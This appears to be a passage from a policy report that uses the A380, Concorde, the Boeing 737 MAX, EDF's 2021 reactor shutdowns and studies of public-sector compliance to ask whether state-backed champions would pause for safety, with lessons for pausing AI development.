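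The customers faced much the same choice as the state bank in Dewatripont and Maskin's refinancing model. They had already paid billions, and a finished aircraft was worth more to them than the remaining cost. They also needed transport aircraft and wanted to protect jobs. It is hard to call the rescue a mistake, as several of these air forces used the A400M to evacuate people from Kabul in 2021. But the fixed price and the right to cancel should have made Airbus careful, and the first time they mattered, the customers did not hold Airbus to the price or cancel.

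Enders had also used the threat of stopping to get money. If a state-backed AI developer announced that it might have to pause, officials could reasonably wonder whether it was worried about safety or opening a negotiation. A developer that was worried about safety would be easier to believe if it asked for nothing in return.

### How the A380 ended

At the end of 2017 Airbus had orders for 311 A380s, and airlines had been cancelling orders. By May 2018 it had delivered 226, leaving 85, many of them in doubt. In mid-January 2018 executives warned that without a new $16 billion order from Emirates, they might have to end the programme. Three days later Emirates said it would go ahead with the order.

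The lending governments then eased the terms of their loans. The amount Airbus expected to repay on its government advances fell by more than $1.4 billion, mostly because of the new terms and revisions to the A380's outlook, according to AJOT's *Airbus super jumbo sheds financial weight in new state aid deal*. Enders said the deal "helps us to carry on" with the aircraft. The same month, he wrote to the British government committing Airbus to staying in Britain after Brexit.

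The new terms spared Airbus the levy on certain deliveries but required it to pay more later. The WTO panel thought this was meant to help Airbus win sales to an important customer, which apparently would not have happened otherwise. A levy raises nothing if the aircraft isn't sold, so the governments may have felt they were giving up very little. PwC, the European Union's consultant in the case, argued that a private lender would have agreed to similar terms to avoid a larger loss.

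The panel was unconvinced. PwC had relied on forecasts that differed widely. Airbus predicted 1,410 deliveries of very large aircraft over twenty years, while another forecaster predicted 405 in a similar category. PwC had also valued money repaid in the distant future the same as money repaid now. And the panel had seen no evidence that the four governments had assessed the A380's prospects for themselves, as a private lender probably would have. Governments that fail to check sales forecasts, which are fairly easy to compare with orders, may not examine a champion's safety tests very closely either.

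The rescue ended on 14 February 2019, when Airbus announced that Emirates had cancelled 39 of its A380 orders and that deliveries of the aircraft would end in 2021. Germany had lent €942 million for the programme, and Airbus had repaid only a third, which left about €600 million at risk, according to DW's *German taxpayers may lose on A380 loan* (2019). But at least one government's contract required repayment if the programme ended.

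None of the lenders seems to have had the power to stop Airbus from ending the programme. American lawyers in the WTO case described the announcement as a private business decision that no government had endorsed or taken part in. The panel also read one of the revised loans as leaving Airbus free to end production before 2028. The French and German governments were Airbus's largest shareholders at the time.

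Airbus could end the A380 largely because it was paying for every further year itself. It had spent the launch loans long before, and the governments had not promised to cover losses on each new aircraft. Airbus also had other aircraft to sell, and Emirates agreed to take 70 of them on the day Airbus announced the decision. Concorde's manufacturers had much less reason to stop, since the British and French governments were paying.

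State money probably did more to start the A380 than to keep it going. The easier loan terms may have kept the programme going for about another year. But an earlier WTO panel concluded that, without launch aid, Airbus couldn't have launched the A380 as originally designed and at the time it did. Government help for AI developers might likewise mainly affect which models they decide to train, long before anyone asks them to stop.

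### The trade dispute and its truce

The United States brought its WTO complaint about Airbus in 2004, and Europe brought one about American support for Boeing. In 2011 the WTO adopted a ruling that launch aid for every Airbus model from the A300 to the A380 had harmed American interests. The WTO's Appellate Body had reversed an initial finding that three of the A380 loans were export subsidies, which WTO rules prohibit outright.

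The parties then argued for years about whether Europe had complied. In 2018 the appeal judges dropped the loans for the older aircraft from the case because the useful lives of those subsidies had ended, but they ruled that the loans for the A380 and the newer A350 were still doing harm. The 2019 panel agreed. Airbus had by then repaid Britain's A350 loan in full, but the panel held that repaying a loan on its cheap terms doesn't remove the benefit. Announcing the end of the A380 didn't remove its subsidies either, because Airbus was still building the aircraft.

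In October 2019 the United States began imposing WTO-approved tariffs on up to $7.5 billion of European goods. The following year Airbus agreed to pay higher interest on its French and Spanish A350 loans, as Hepher reported for Reuters. The WTO also ruled against American support for Boeing and let Europe impose tariffs on about $4 billion of American goods.

In June 2021 the European Union and the United States suspended their tariffs for five years and agreed to finance new airliners only on market terms. When the five years ran out in July 2026, the European Union kept its tariffs on hold because the United States had not brought its own back, according to MLex's *EU Commission prolongs pause on tariffs in Airbus-Boeing dispute* (2026).

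The truce was already under strain. In June the European Investment Bank, which the EU's member states own, had offered Airbus up to €3 billion for research. EIB (2026) called Airbus a "European aerospace champion" and said the two had signed a first loan of €1 billion. On 26 October Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, complained that he still had no details of what he called the bank's "largest loan ever" (Rogelberg, *The U.S. and EU could break their tariff truce*, 2026). An EU spokesperson replied that the loan complied with the agreement and was not launch aid for a specific new aircraft. Neither side had reimposed its tariffs by late October (Naharnet, *US official warns EU Airbus loan puts trade deal at risk*, 2026).

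Outsiders can't easily tell who is right, because they can't see the terms of the loan. Even the WTO's published ruling blacks out the amounts and many of the dates in the A380 contracts. A treaty that forbade governments to pay their AI developers to keep going would have the same weakness. It would also need a faster way to settle disputes, since fifteen years passed between the American complaint and the first tariffs.

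### Stopping for money and stopping for safety

The A380 shows that a firm can end a famous project even when governments own shares in it and it still owes them money. But Airbus stopped because its customers had left, and stopping saved it money. An AI developer with a worrying test result would probably still have customers waiting. Airbus was closer to that position in January 2018, when Emirates offered it a large order, and it continued the programme.

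Time also matters more in AI. Airbus took more than two years to wind down the A380, and no competitor could have designed a replacement in that time. Leading AI developers are often only months apart. An aircraft maker's order book is public, so its lenders and rivals can tell early when a programme is in trouble. The reason for a safety pause, however, may be a test that only the developer has run.

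Three famous aircraft are also a poor sample. People remember Concorde because it was expensive and beautiful, and they forget the projects that governments quietly abandoned. The British government cancelled the TSR-2, an advanced bomber, in April 1965, three months after it gave up trying to leave Concorde. Unlike Concorde, the TSR-2 had no foreign partner that could sue.

Concorde provides some evidence about stopping for safety. After one crashed near Paris in July 2000 and killed 113 people, Air France, which was majority-owned by the French state, grounded its Concordes at once. British Airways, a private company, resumed flights the next day and continued for three weeks, until regulators were about to withdraw the aircraft's airworthiness certificate. Concorde did not carry paying passengers again until November 2001.

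State-owned Air France stopped flying Concorde sooner than the privately owned British Airways, but Air France had also just lost an aircraft. Both governments then let their regulators ground Concorde, a symbol of national pride, for more than a year. The grounding halted the use of about a dozen old aircraft, and no other manufacturer had a supersonic airliner to sell in the meantime. Boeing had far more to lose in 2019, when regulators grounded the 737 MAX while Airbus was selling a direct competitor.

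## Who stopped Boeing when its aircraft were unsafe?

Boeing is a private company and could have stopped selling the 737 MAX whenever it thought the aircraft was dangerous. Two of them crashed within five months, in October 2018 and March 2019, and killed 346 people. Boeing kept delivering the aircraft after the first crash. After the second, China, Britain and many other countries grounded it before the United States did. When a panel blew out of another MAX in 2024, the American regulator acted within a day.

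### Why Boeing counts as a champion

The American government supports Boeing in ways beyond the subsidies that the WTO ruled against. The Export-Import Bank, a federal agency, has backed so many loans to foreign airlines buying Boeing jets that critics call it the "Bank of Boeing". Defence and space work brings in roughly a third of the company's revenue. Presidents also help sell its aircraft. China committed to buying 200 of them during President Trump's trip to Beijing in 2026, according to the investor site Barchart. Boeing employs well over 150,000 people, and MiGFlug's *Boeing Cranks the 737 MAX Line Back Up* (2026) calls it the country's largest exporter.

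Boeing came close to needing a rescue in March 2020, when the MAX was still grounded and airlines had lost most of their passengers to the pandemic. It asked for at least $60 billion of public and private credit for aerospace manufacturers. Congress set aside $17 billion in loans for firms critical to national security, which many people took to mean Boeing. The company never used the money, because private investors lent it $25 billion. Some of them may have reasoned that the government would not let it fail.

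### Boeing employees who certified Boeing aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify an airliner before it can carry passengers in the United States. It doesn't have enough staff to check everything, so the law lets it delegate. The FAA and the manufacturer divide the work into certification plans, and the FAA decides which plans to check itself. Boeing employees called authorised representatives check the rest on the FAA's behalf, but Boeing pays their salaries. Other countries have similar systems because the manufacturer's engineers usually know the aircraft best.

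During the MAX programme, Boeing's share of this work rose from a third to nearly 90 percent in three years, according to charts from the Transportation Department's inspector general described in Negroni's *Investigation Shows Early Deception by Boeing on 737 Max*.

Both crashes involved MCAS, software that pushed the aircraft's nose down in certain conditions to offset the effect of new, larger engines. It relied on a single sensor, so one faulty reading could trigger it repeatedly. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes how the FAA came to know so little about MCAS.

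In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes pilots will respond within four seconds. Four authorised representatives knew about the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In 2013 Boeing staff decided to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact", and one of the representatives agreed.

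In March 2016 Boeing managers approved a redesign that made MCAS more powerful at low speeds. Hours later, Boeing got the FAA's permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who gave permission didn't know about the redesign. The committee couldn't tell whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps.

The inspector general also found that Boeing hadn't submitted certification documents on the changes, according to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020). A second report concluded that the FAA did not completely understand MCAS, and the FAA accepted all 14 of that report's recommendations (Aviación al Día, 2021).

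In a survey Boeing ran in 2016, 39 percent of the authorised representatives who answered perceived "undue pressure". The House committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own engineers in Boeing's favour, for example on lightning protection for the 787. But the committee looked only at Boeing's delegation programme, so we can't tell from its findings whether the FAA treats less important manufacturers more strictly.

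AI developers also run many of the tests that could trigger a pause. Their testers are usually even less independent than Boeing's representatives, who at least formally answered to a regulator.

### A factory manager who asked for a pause

In June 2018 Boeing was raising MAX production from 47 to 52 aircraft a month. Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory in Renton, near Seattle, wrote to the head of the 737 programme that exhausted workers were skipping established procedures. He recommended shutting down the production line for a while.

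They met five weeks later. Pierson said the military would stop in such a situation, and he recalls being told, "The military is not a profit-making organization". Boeing kept raising production, and Pierson retired early that August. Others at the factory had also asked about stopping the line. According to a *Seattle Times* report that the House committee cites, managers told them it was impossible because of the effect on suppliers, airlines and Boeing's share price.

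A pause might not have prevented the crashes, which investigators attributed largely to the design of MCAS. The episode is still the clearest test of whether Boeing would stop on its own when an experienced insider warned of danger. None of the managers' reasons involved the government, and a private company without state backing could have given the same ones.

### How the MAX came to be grounded

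Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. Boeing and the FAA reminded pilots how to respond if the aircraft pushed its own nose down, and Boeing began rewriting the software.

In December, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed MCAS. The agency let the MAX keep flying, which may have seemed reasonable because Boeing expected a fix by July 2019 and 15 crashes spread over decades meant a fairly low risk in any few months. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft between the two crashes, which exposed more people to the risk. In January, Boeing told the FAA that the MCAS differences between the MAX and the older 737 did not affect flight safety.

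Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people.

| Date | What regulators did | What Boeing did |
|---|---|---|
| 11 March | China grounded the MAX; the FAA said it had no data that justified action | Promised a software update within weeks |
| 12 March | Singapore, Australia, Britain, France, Germany and others grounded it; the FAA still saw "no basis to order grounding the aircraft" | Expressed full confidence in the MAX; its chief executive telephoned President Trump to say it was safe |
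| 13 March | Canada grounded it, followed by the United States at 3 p.m. | Showed the FAA new evidence, then recommended grounding the whole fleet |

The evidence was a comparison of the two flight paths and a part from the crash site showing that the wing flaps were up, the position in which MCAS can activate. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of safety, told the House committee that Boeing presented this evidence and asked him what he was going to do. Boeing therefore helped make the case against its own aircraft, though very late. By then the United States was almost alone in letting the MAX fly, and it is hard to say whether the evidence or this isolation mattered more to the FAA.

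Some foreign regulators had mixed motives. China was in a trade dispute with the United States and was developing a competing airliner, and several European countries build Airbus aircraft. But Singapore, Oman and Mongolia didn't make airliners. All of these countries had less to lose than the United States if Boeing suffered, and none of them needed US permission to act. A foreign government could likewise keep an AI model off its own market, but it couldn't stop the developer from training a more capable one at home.

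### Twenty months on the ground

Boeing kept building the MAX after the grounding. It cut production to 42 a month and parked hundreds of aircraft it couldn't deliver. In December 2019, once it was clear that the FAA wouldn't approve the MAX's return to service that year, Boeing announced it would stop production in January. It started again in May 2020. This was by far Boeing's longest voluntary halt in the MAX affair, but it came ten months after the second crash, and Boeing stopped mainly because it had less and less reason to build aircraft that airlines couldn't fly.

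The FAA became stricter during this period. Some of the MAX's electrical wires ran too close together, and the company agreed to separate them after the FAA rejected Boeing's argument for leaving them in place. But Senate Commerce Committee staff found that Boeing had improperly influenced the FAA's new simulator tests of how quickly pilots react to an MCAS failure.

The FAA cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020. European regulators waited until January 2021, and Chinese airlines didn't carry passengers on it again until January 2023. Before the crashes, foreign authorities had mostly trusted the FAA's certificates, which had greatly helped Boeing's exports. A government that is lenient with its champion can make the champion's products harder to sell.

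### The door plug and the production cap

On 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused emergency exit, blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died. Aviación al Día reports that four bolts meant to hold the panel in place were missing. The FAA grounded 171 similar aircraft the next day. Later that month it let them fly again after inspections, but told Boeing that it couldn't increase MAX production or open new production lines until the agency was satisfied with the company's quality control. In practice this capped production at 38 aircraft a month.

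To raise the cap, Boeing has to show steady results on six measures that it agreed with the FAA, including hours spent redoing work, parts shortages and employee proficiency. FAA inspectors then check the factory. Yamat and Funk (2025) report that the agency raised the limit to 42 a month in October 2025 after extensive reviews of Boeing's production lines. According to AviationPros, in May 2026 Boeing ran a trial at 47 a month, passed a final "capstone review" and got permission to build at that rate.

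The limit was still 47 aircraft a month in early December 2026. Boeing wants to reach 52 in 2027 (CAPA, *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027*) and eventually 63 (AirlineGeeks, *Boeing CEO*). It has built a fourth production line in Everett, Washington, but the FAA must finish an audit before Boeing can deliver aircraft from it (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026, *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle*).

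The cap is a working example of pacing. It has slowed a national champion for almost three years without stopping it, and it rises only after the company passes an inspection. It is also easy to verify, because anyone can count finished aircraft. A similar rule for AI might cap the computing power a developer can use for training and raise the cap after each successful audit, though outsiders would find computing power harder to count than aircraft.

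The FAA also imposed the cap on Boeing alone, while Airbus was free to build as many aircraft as it could. This is some of the best evidence that a government will slow its own champion during a race with a foreign competitor. Falling behind is less dangerous for Boeing than for an AI developer, though. Airbus has a backlog of many years, so an airline tired of waiting for a MAX can't quickly get an Airbus instead.

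The cap probably limited Boeing's production less than it appears to have. Boeing deliberately slowed down in early 2024, then lost weeks to a strike, and didn't reach the cap of 38 aircraft a month until the spring of 2025. Even with permission to build 47, it took longer than planned to settle at that rate because it couldn't make wings fast enough, according to Airways' *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX*. The cap's main effect may have been to remove the temptation to hurry.

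There will be pressure to keep raising the production rate, since the increase to 47 aircraft a month meant hundreds of new jobs in Everett (Lynnwood Times, *FAA approves Boeing 737 MAX Production increase to 47 aircraft monthly*, 2026). So far the FAA seems to have kept some distance from Boeing. In August 2026 it certified a smaller version of the MAX after almost a decade of review, and said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on the flight controls and other critical systems (FAA, 2026).

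### The criminal case

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States by misleading the FAA about MCAS. Under a deferred prosecution agreement, the department would drop the charge after three years if Boeing complied with the terms. Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion, but $1.77 billion was compensation for airlines and $500 million was for the victims' families. The criminal penalty was $243.6 million, less than five days of Boeing's gross profit in 2018. Boeing estimated the cost of the grounding at more than $18 billion, over 70 times the criminal penalty.

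The families said that prosecutors had negotiated the agreement without telling them. In October 2022, Reed O'Connor, a federal judge in Texas, ruled that the department had violated their legal right to be consulted, but later concluded that he couldn't give them a remedy. Their lawyer, Paul Cassell, recounts this in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026).

The door plug blew out two days before the agreement was due to expire. In May 2024 the department said that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up an adequate compliance programme, and in July Boeing agreed to plead guilty. The families opposed the plea deal as too lenient. O'Connor rejected it that December, partly because it gave the court too small a role in choosing and supervising an independent monitor.

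A weaker deal followed in 2025, when the department agreed not to prosecute at all if Boeing paid $1.1 billion and made reforms. About $455 million of this was for Boeing to spend on its own safety and compliance, and a consultant chosen by Boeing replaced the independent monitor. O'Connor dismissed the case that November at the government's request, although he disagreed with its decision (Wicho (2025), in *Boeing se libra, probablemente para siempre, del juicio*).

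Thirty-one families asked the Fifth Circuit appeals court to revive the case, and Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, filed a brief supporting them. The court rejected their request on 31 March, finding that the Justice Department had not violated the families' rights (Fifth Circuit, 2026). In May it refused to rehear the case, saying it had no jurisdiction to review the dismissal, according to *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (Curley, 2026). Boeing now faces no criminal trial over the crashes as long as it keeps to the 2025 agreement.

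### Did Boeing's importance soften the penalties?

The Justice Department said that the 2025 agreement secured money and safety improvements immediately, without the risk of losing at trial. That risk was real, since a jury in 2022 had acquitted the only person it had prosecuted over the MAX, Boeing's former chief technical pilot Mark Forkner. McGraw Hill's *U.S. Appeals Court Refuses to Reopen Boeing 737 Max Criminal Case* (2026) reports that prosecutors also told the appeals court they had "solicited and weighed" the families' views for years. Catherine Berthet, whose daughter died in the Ethiopian crash, said the court's decision showed an inability to see where the public's best interests lie.

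Boeing's importance may still have played a part. A conviction could have put its government contracts at risk, though the Pentagon would have had a strong reason to grant an exemption. But the Justice Department was willing to accept a guilty plea in 2024, which suggests that it hadn't ruled out a conviction. It also gave Airbus, Europe's champion, a deferred prosecution agreement over bribery in January 2020. Prosecutors may be lenient with any large company that can afford to settle.

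### Where the stops came from

| Stop | Who acted first | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 787 grounding, January 2013 | Japanese airlines, followed by the FAA | Two battery failures; nobody died |
| MAX grounding, March 2019 | China, followed by many other foreign regulators | Two crashes |
| MAX production halt, January 2020 | Boeing | It couldn't deliver the aircraft |
| MAX 9 grounding, January 2024 | Alaska Airlines, followed by the FAA | The door-plug failure |
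| One-day halt at the Renton factory, January 2024 | Boeing | A review of quality after the door-plug failure |
| Production cap, since January 2024 | The FAA | Poor quality control |

The table shows only one clear case of Boeing stopping for safety. It lasted a day, and the FAA was already watching closely. The FAA acted quickly in 2013 and 2024 but slowly in 2019, so a champion's home regulator is sometimes willing to act. In 2019, the FAA had already decided that the MAX could keep flying while Boeing fixed MCAS, and grounding it would have meant admitting that this decision was a mistake.

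Every safety stop in the table followed a visible failure. An AI developer that promises to pause after a bad test result is promising to act on a prediction, before anything has gone wrong in public. The nearest equivalent in Boeing's case is the FAA's December 2018 estimate of 15 more crashes, and neither Boeing nor the FAA stopped the MAX because of it.

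## Do state-owned enterprises obey safety rules less than private firms?

Boeing is a private company, so its history isn't evidence of how a state-owned firm behaves. State ownership might make a firm safer, because officials have reasons to protect the public that shareholders lack, but it might also make regulators reluctant to punish the firm. The best direct comparison is of American power plants, hospitals and water utilities, where public bodies broke environmental rules somewhat more often than private firms. But in December 2021 EDF, the French state's electricity company, shut down working reactors over a defect that had not yet hurt anyone, whereas Boeing did not ground the 737 MAX before its defect had hurt people.

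### Public and private plants under the same laws

Konisky and Teodoro (2015), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, compared public and private facilities that do the same job under the same American laws. Their Clean Air Act data covered 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011, 532 of them public. Their Safe Drinking Water Act data covered 4,277 water utilities from 2010 to 2013, 3,797 of them public. A public hospital may serve a poorer area than a private one, so they adjusted for local poverty and unemployment, as well as past violations and differences between states.

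| Outcome | Public facilities compared with private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking any air rule in a given year | About 9% more likely | Yes |
| Serious or persistent air violations | About 20% more likely | Yes |
| Health violations in drinking water | 14% more | Yes |
| Failures to test water or report results properly | 29% more | Yes |
| Any sanction after an air violation | About 1% less likely | No |
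| A financial penalty after an air violation | About 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal action after a water violation | About 3 percentage points less likely | No |

About 11 percent of the power plants and hospitals were breaking some air rule, and public ownership raised the chance by only about one percentage point. The 29 percent difference in testing and reporting is probably the most informative, because managers control that work, whereas a health violation may only mean that the local river was dirty.

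When Konisky and Teodoro widened the air sample to every type of facility that reports to the federal government, public facilities still broke the rules more often, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. They attribute this to the variety of facilities in the wider sample. The evidence on penalties is weaker than the evidence on violations. They argue that even a statistically insignificant difference in water enforcement is meaningful because their data cover nearly every large utility. But chance can affect who gets punished even when the records are complete.

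These figures also include only recorded violations. *The effect of local monitoring on nuclear safety and compliance* (Bizet, Bonev and Leveque) found that local monitoring made French nuclear plants comply better with the rules for reporting their own incidents but had little or no direct effect on safety. A plant may therefore have more recorded violations because its staff report them more honestly, even if it is no more dangerous. Konisky and Teodoro think that any such bias in the water data would hide violations by public utilities, which would make the true difference larger than the one they found.

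### Why a public body might risk a violation

In Konisky and Teodoro's theory, public and private managers both weigh the burden of obeying a rule against the expected consequences of breaking it, but they face different burdens and consequences. A private firm can often pass the expense of new equipment on to its customers, whereas a public manager has to persuade politicians to approve higher charges or a bigger budget, which takes effort and may fail.

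As an invented example, suppose a filter costs 10 and the fine for not having one is 40. A private plant has a 25 percent chance of being fined and would lose, on average, another 2 in business from bad publicity. Breaking the rule would cost it 12 on average, so it buys the filter. A public plant has a 20 percent chance of being fined and no business to lose, so breaking the rule would cost it only 8 on average, and it goes without the filter. If getting the money approved also takes political effort that its manager considers as burdensome as spending 3, the plant has even less reason to buy one.

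The regulator has its own reasons to be lenient with public bodies. Fining one takes money from the same public the regulator is supposed to protect, and it can't realistically close a town's only water supplier. Public bodies also tend to be more successful when they appeal to politicians. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a power company owned by the federal government, lost a series of rulings over environmental laws that were holding up its Tellico Dam, but it eventually got an exemption through legislation.

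Only part of this theory fits a state-backed AI developer. Local governments owned 87 percent of the public power plants and 95 percent of the public water utilities. A town council that has to raise water bills is short of money, but a national champion may not be. The regulator's reluctance to punish probably applies to a national champion too, and may be stronger, because a government would lose much more if its only AI developer failed than if one town were fined. A private champion can benefit from the same reluctance, as Boeing may have done.

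### Owners who lose money when a plant stops

A firm that can pass its costs on to others has less reason to prevent expensive failures. American nuclear plants provide a test of this, although it compares regulated prices with market prices, not state ownership with private ownership. Around 2000, regulated utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent producers, which sell electricity at market prices. A regulated utility could usually recover its costs through the prices it was allowed to charge, while an independent producer lost profit every day a reactor was off.

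Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, estimated the effect of selling reactors by comparing the change in safety at those that utilities sold with the change at those they kept. She estimated that the sales reduced fires, sudden power changes caused by malfunctions, serious enforcement actions and workers' exposure to radiation, and increased electricity production. Hausman suggests that the new owners improved maintenance because they wanted to avoid long shutdowns.

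Her estimates were imprecise because such events are rare. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, re-examined emergency shutdowns, correcting what they saw as errors in the data and method. They found a much smaller improvement, which was statistically insignificant when they excluded 2008 and 2009. Hausman responded to their criticisms in *Comment* (2019). The sales may not have made the reactors safer, but neither analysis found that profit-seeking owners neglected safety, as some policymakers had feared. Neither could directly measure the risk of a catastrophic accident.

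Hausman points out that her explanation also depends on a regulator that can close an unsafe plant. An owner who loses money whenever the regulator closes a reactor has a reason to keep it safe. If the regulator couldn't close it, the same owner might make more money by running it with a fault. Market pressure alone would therefore do little to make a private AI developer pause.

### Political connections without state ownership

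A firm can also have influence over officials without belonging to the state. Fisman and Wang (2015), in *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections*, studied publicly traded Chinese firms from 2008 to 2013. They counted a firm as connected if its chief executive or another top executive had held a high-level government post. Connected firms had 8.4 workplace deaths a year per 100,000 employees, compared with 2.4 at other firms, according to NBER's *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections in China*. After adjusting for other differences, Fisman and Wang still found a death rate two to three times as high at connected firms.

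Fisman and Wang's results didn't change when they took state ownership into account, so the results are evidence about political connections, not about state-owned firms. Companies that hire former officials may also be more dangerous for some other reason. But Fisman and Wang found little sign that differences in management talent or in the reporting of deaths explained the gap between connected and unconnected firms, and the pattern held within individual firms as connected executives came and went.

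Connected firms had fewer reported safety violations than other firms in years without a fatal accident, but just as many in years with one. In the 30 trading days after a fatal accident, their shares fell by as much as 9 percent relative to those of other firms. They also became less likely to employ connected executives. Connections therefore seem to have spared these firms the cost of complying with safety rules until somebody died, and to have helped them much less afterwards. This is nearly the reverse of charity hazard, in which people take fewer precautions because they expect help after a disaster.

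Officials' promotion incentives also mattered. China's central government sets each province a ceiling on workplace deaths, and from 2005 some provinces made the promotion of local officials depend on meeting safety targets. Death rates were lower under these rules, mainly at politically connected firms. Fisman and Wang call this result suggestive because provinces chose whether to adopt the rules, and officials with targets also have a reason to hide deaths. If the improvement was real, a government could make a favoured AI developer safer by tying its regulators' promotions to safety, without changing who owns the developer.

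### EDF's decision to shut its reactors

EDF, which was about 84 percent state-owned in 2022, operates all 56 of France's nuclear reactors. In October 2021, during a ten-yearly inspection of the first reactor at its Civaux plant, EDF found signs of damage near welds in the safety injection pipes, which carry water into the reactor in an emergency. It reported them to ASN, the independent nuclear regulator. In November, EDF shut the second Civaux reactor earlier than planned and found similar signs there.

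EDF then cut out pieces of pipe from the first reactor, and laboratory tests showed stress corrosion, a type of cracking that nobody had expected there. On 15 December, EDF (2021) announced that it would also shut the two reactors at Chooz, which have the same design, "as a precautionary measure". One was due to stop the next day and the other on 18 December.

EDF stopped two working reactors at Chooz on indirect evidence, namely cracks at another plant and signals from earlier ultrasonic checks at Chooz. Inspectors had classified those signals as spurious, according to ASN's *Stress corrosion phenomenon detected on Civaux 1 and 2, Chooz B2* (2022). The checks were designed to find a different kind of damage and were less effective at detecting stress corrosion. By the end of January, EDF had found similar signs of damage in one of the two reactors and was still checking the other.

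ASN's *Stress corrosion phenomenon detected on the safety injection system* describes the shutdown as EDF's own decision, and IRSN, the state's technical institute for nuclear safety, judged it satisfactory (2021). But EDF couldn't end the pause without ASN, which inspected the plants, asked for more analysis, and had to rule on the repairs and on when the reactors could restart.

EDF closed reactors when France could hardly spare the electricity. AFP's *Safety concerns raised for third French nuclear plant* (2022) reported growing concern about the country's power capacity at the height of winter, after EDF found the same defect at Penly, a plant with a different design. Five reactors were then offline with known or suspected cracks. By the time the regulator approved EDF's plan for inspecting the rest, 12 reactors were closed for corrosion checks and repairs, according to World Nuclear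 News' *Regulator approves EDF's plan for checking corrosion issues*.

On 1 November 2022 only 30 of France's 56 reactors were running, according to EDF's *Universal Registration Document 2022*. Some of the others were off for maintenance that the pandemic had delayed. Nuclear output for the year was 279 terawatt-hours, 23 percent less than in 2021. That was the lowest output since 1988, and France became a net importer of electricity for the first time since 1980, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

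EDF accepted a loss of that size over several decisions. In December 2021 it expected the shutdowns at Civaux and Chooz to reduce output by about 1 terawatt-hour by the end of the year, and it couldn't have known how many other reactors had cracks or how expensive electricity would become. But it kept inspecting as the losses grew, and later decided to replace the vulnerable pipes in a whole class of reactors as a precaution.

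### Who paid for the lost electricity

EDF lost €17.9 billion in 2022, according to its *2022 Annual Results* (2023). The corrosion caused only part of this loss. Enerdata's *EDF (France) posted a €17.9bn loss in 2022* also cites low hydropower output and the government's limits on consumer prices. EDF generated too little electricity and had to buy more at very high prices. A former chief executive called it "surreal" that EDF was buying electricity at €100 a unit and selling it to its rivals at €46.

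The government thus increased EDF's loss before paying for any of it. Its price cap protected consumers at EDF's expense, and in February 2023 EDF was seeking €8.34 billion in compensation from the state through a Paris court (BNN Bloomberg, 2023). EDF also borrowed heavily, and its net debt rose by half to €64.5 billion.

The state owned about 84 percent of EDF, so on paper it bore roughly €15 billion of the loss, and private shareholders bore the rest. The state then bought them out at €12 a share. That was 53 percent above the share price just before the government proposed the purchase in July 2022, according to The Brussels Times' *French government makes €9.7 billion bid to renationalise EDF*. The buyout cost €9.7 billion, and by June 2023 the state owned the whole company (The Local's *Shares of renationalised French power firm EDF delisted*).

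Taxpayers therefore eventually took on most of the cost. But the government proposed the buyout almost seven months after the Chooz shutdown, so EDF is unlikely to have counted on it. Its managers may still have assumed that the state would never let the company fail.

### Would an AI developer be in EDF's position?

| What made stopping easier for EDF | State-backed AI developer | Private AI developer |
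|---|---|---|
| Laboratory tests could confirm the defect | Seldom | Seldom |
| An independent regulator controlled the restart | Not for training | Not for training |
| No rival could overtake it during the shutdown | No | No |
| The state could absorb the loss | Possibly | Unlikely; investors would bear it |

EDF could check for cracks by cutting open a pipe. An AI developer often can't determine so easily whether a model is dangerous, as Anthropic found with its tests of biological knowledge. Still, EDF shut the Chooz reactors on a prediction, when it had confirmed the cracks only at Civaux, so it can't have needed certainty to act. Neither Boeing nor the FAA acted on a prediction with the 737 MAX.

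The regulator, ASN, may have influenced EDF without giving an order. EDF had to report the cracks to ASN and could reasonably expect an order to stop if it did nothing. The FAA had similar power over Boeing but relied on the company's own employees for much of its information. No AI developer appears to need a regulator's approval to resume training after a pause.

State ownership helped EDF survive a loss that might have ruined a private company. It is less clear whether it made EDF more willing to stop, since the state would probably have paid for an accident too. EDF also had reason to be cautious because an accident at Chooz could have closed its other 55 reactors, as Fukushima closed nearly all of Japan's. Running two suspect reactors therefore put the whole business at risk. An AI developer that was its country's only champion would face a similar risk.

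EDF also had no competitor that could build a fleet of reactors while its own were off. Other producers sold electricity at high prices during the shutdown, but they couldn't replace EDF. By February 2023 EDF had 43 reactors running again, and their electricity was as useful as before. An AI model withdrawn for fourteen months would probably have to compete with several newer and better ones when it returned.

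## Can a government stop a defence contractor it depends on?

The United States needs its defence contractors' weapons much as France needed EDF's electricity. The Department of Defense is the main customer of the largest contractors and also oversees their work, and the government has rescued at least one of them. Since 2009, American law has presumed that a weapons programme ends if its cost rises too far, but an official can override this by certifying that the programme should continue, and usually does.

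### The Lockheed guarantee

Lockheed, then the Pentagon's largest contractor, nearly went bankrupt in 1971. It had lost heavily on the C-5A, a military transport plane. Then Rolls-Royce, which was making the engines for Lockheed's new TriStar airliner, collapsed. The British government would finance the engines only if the US government made sure Lockheed survived. Congress agreed to guarantee up to $250 million of bank loans, by 192 votes to 189 in the House and 49 to 48 in the Senate.

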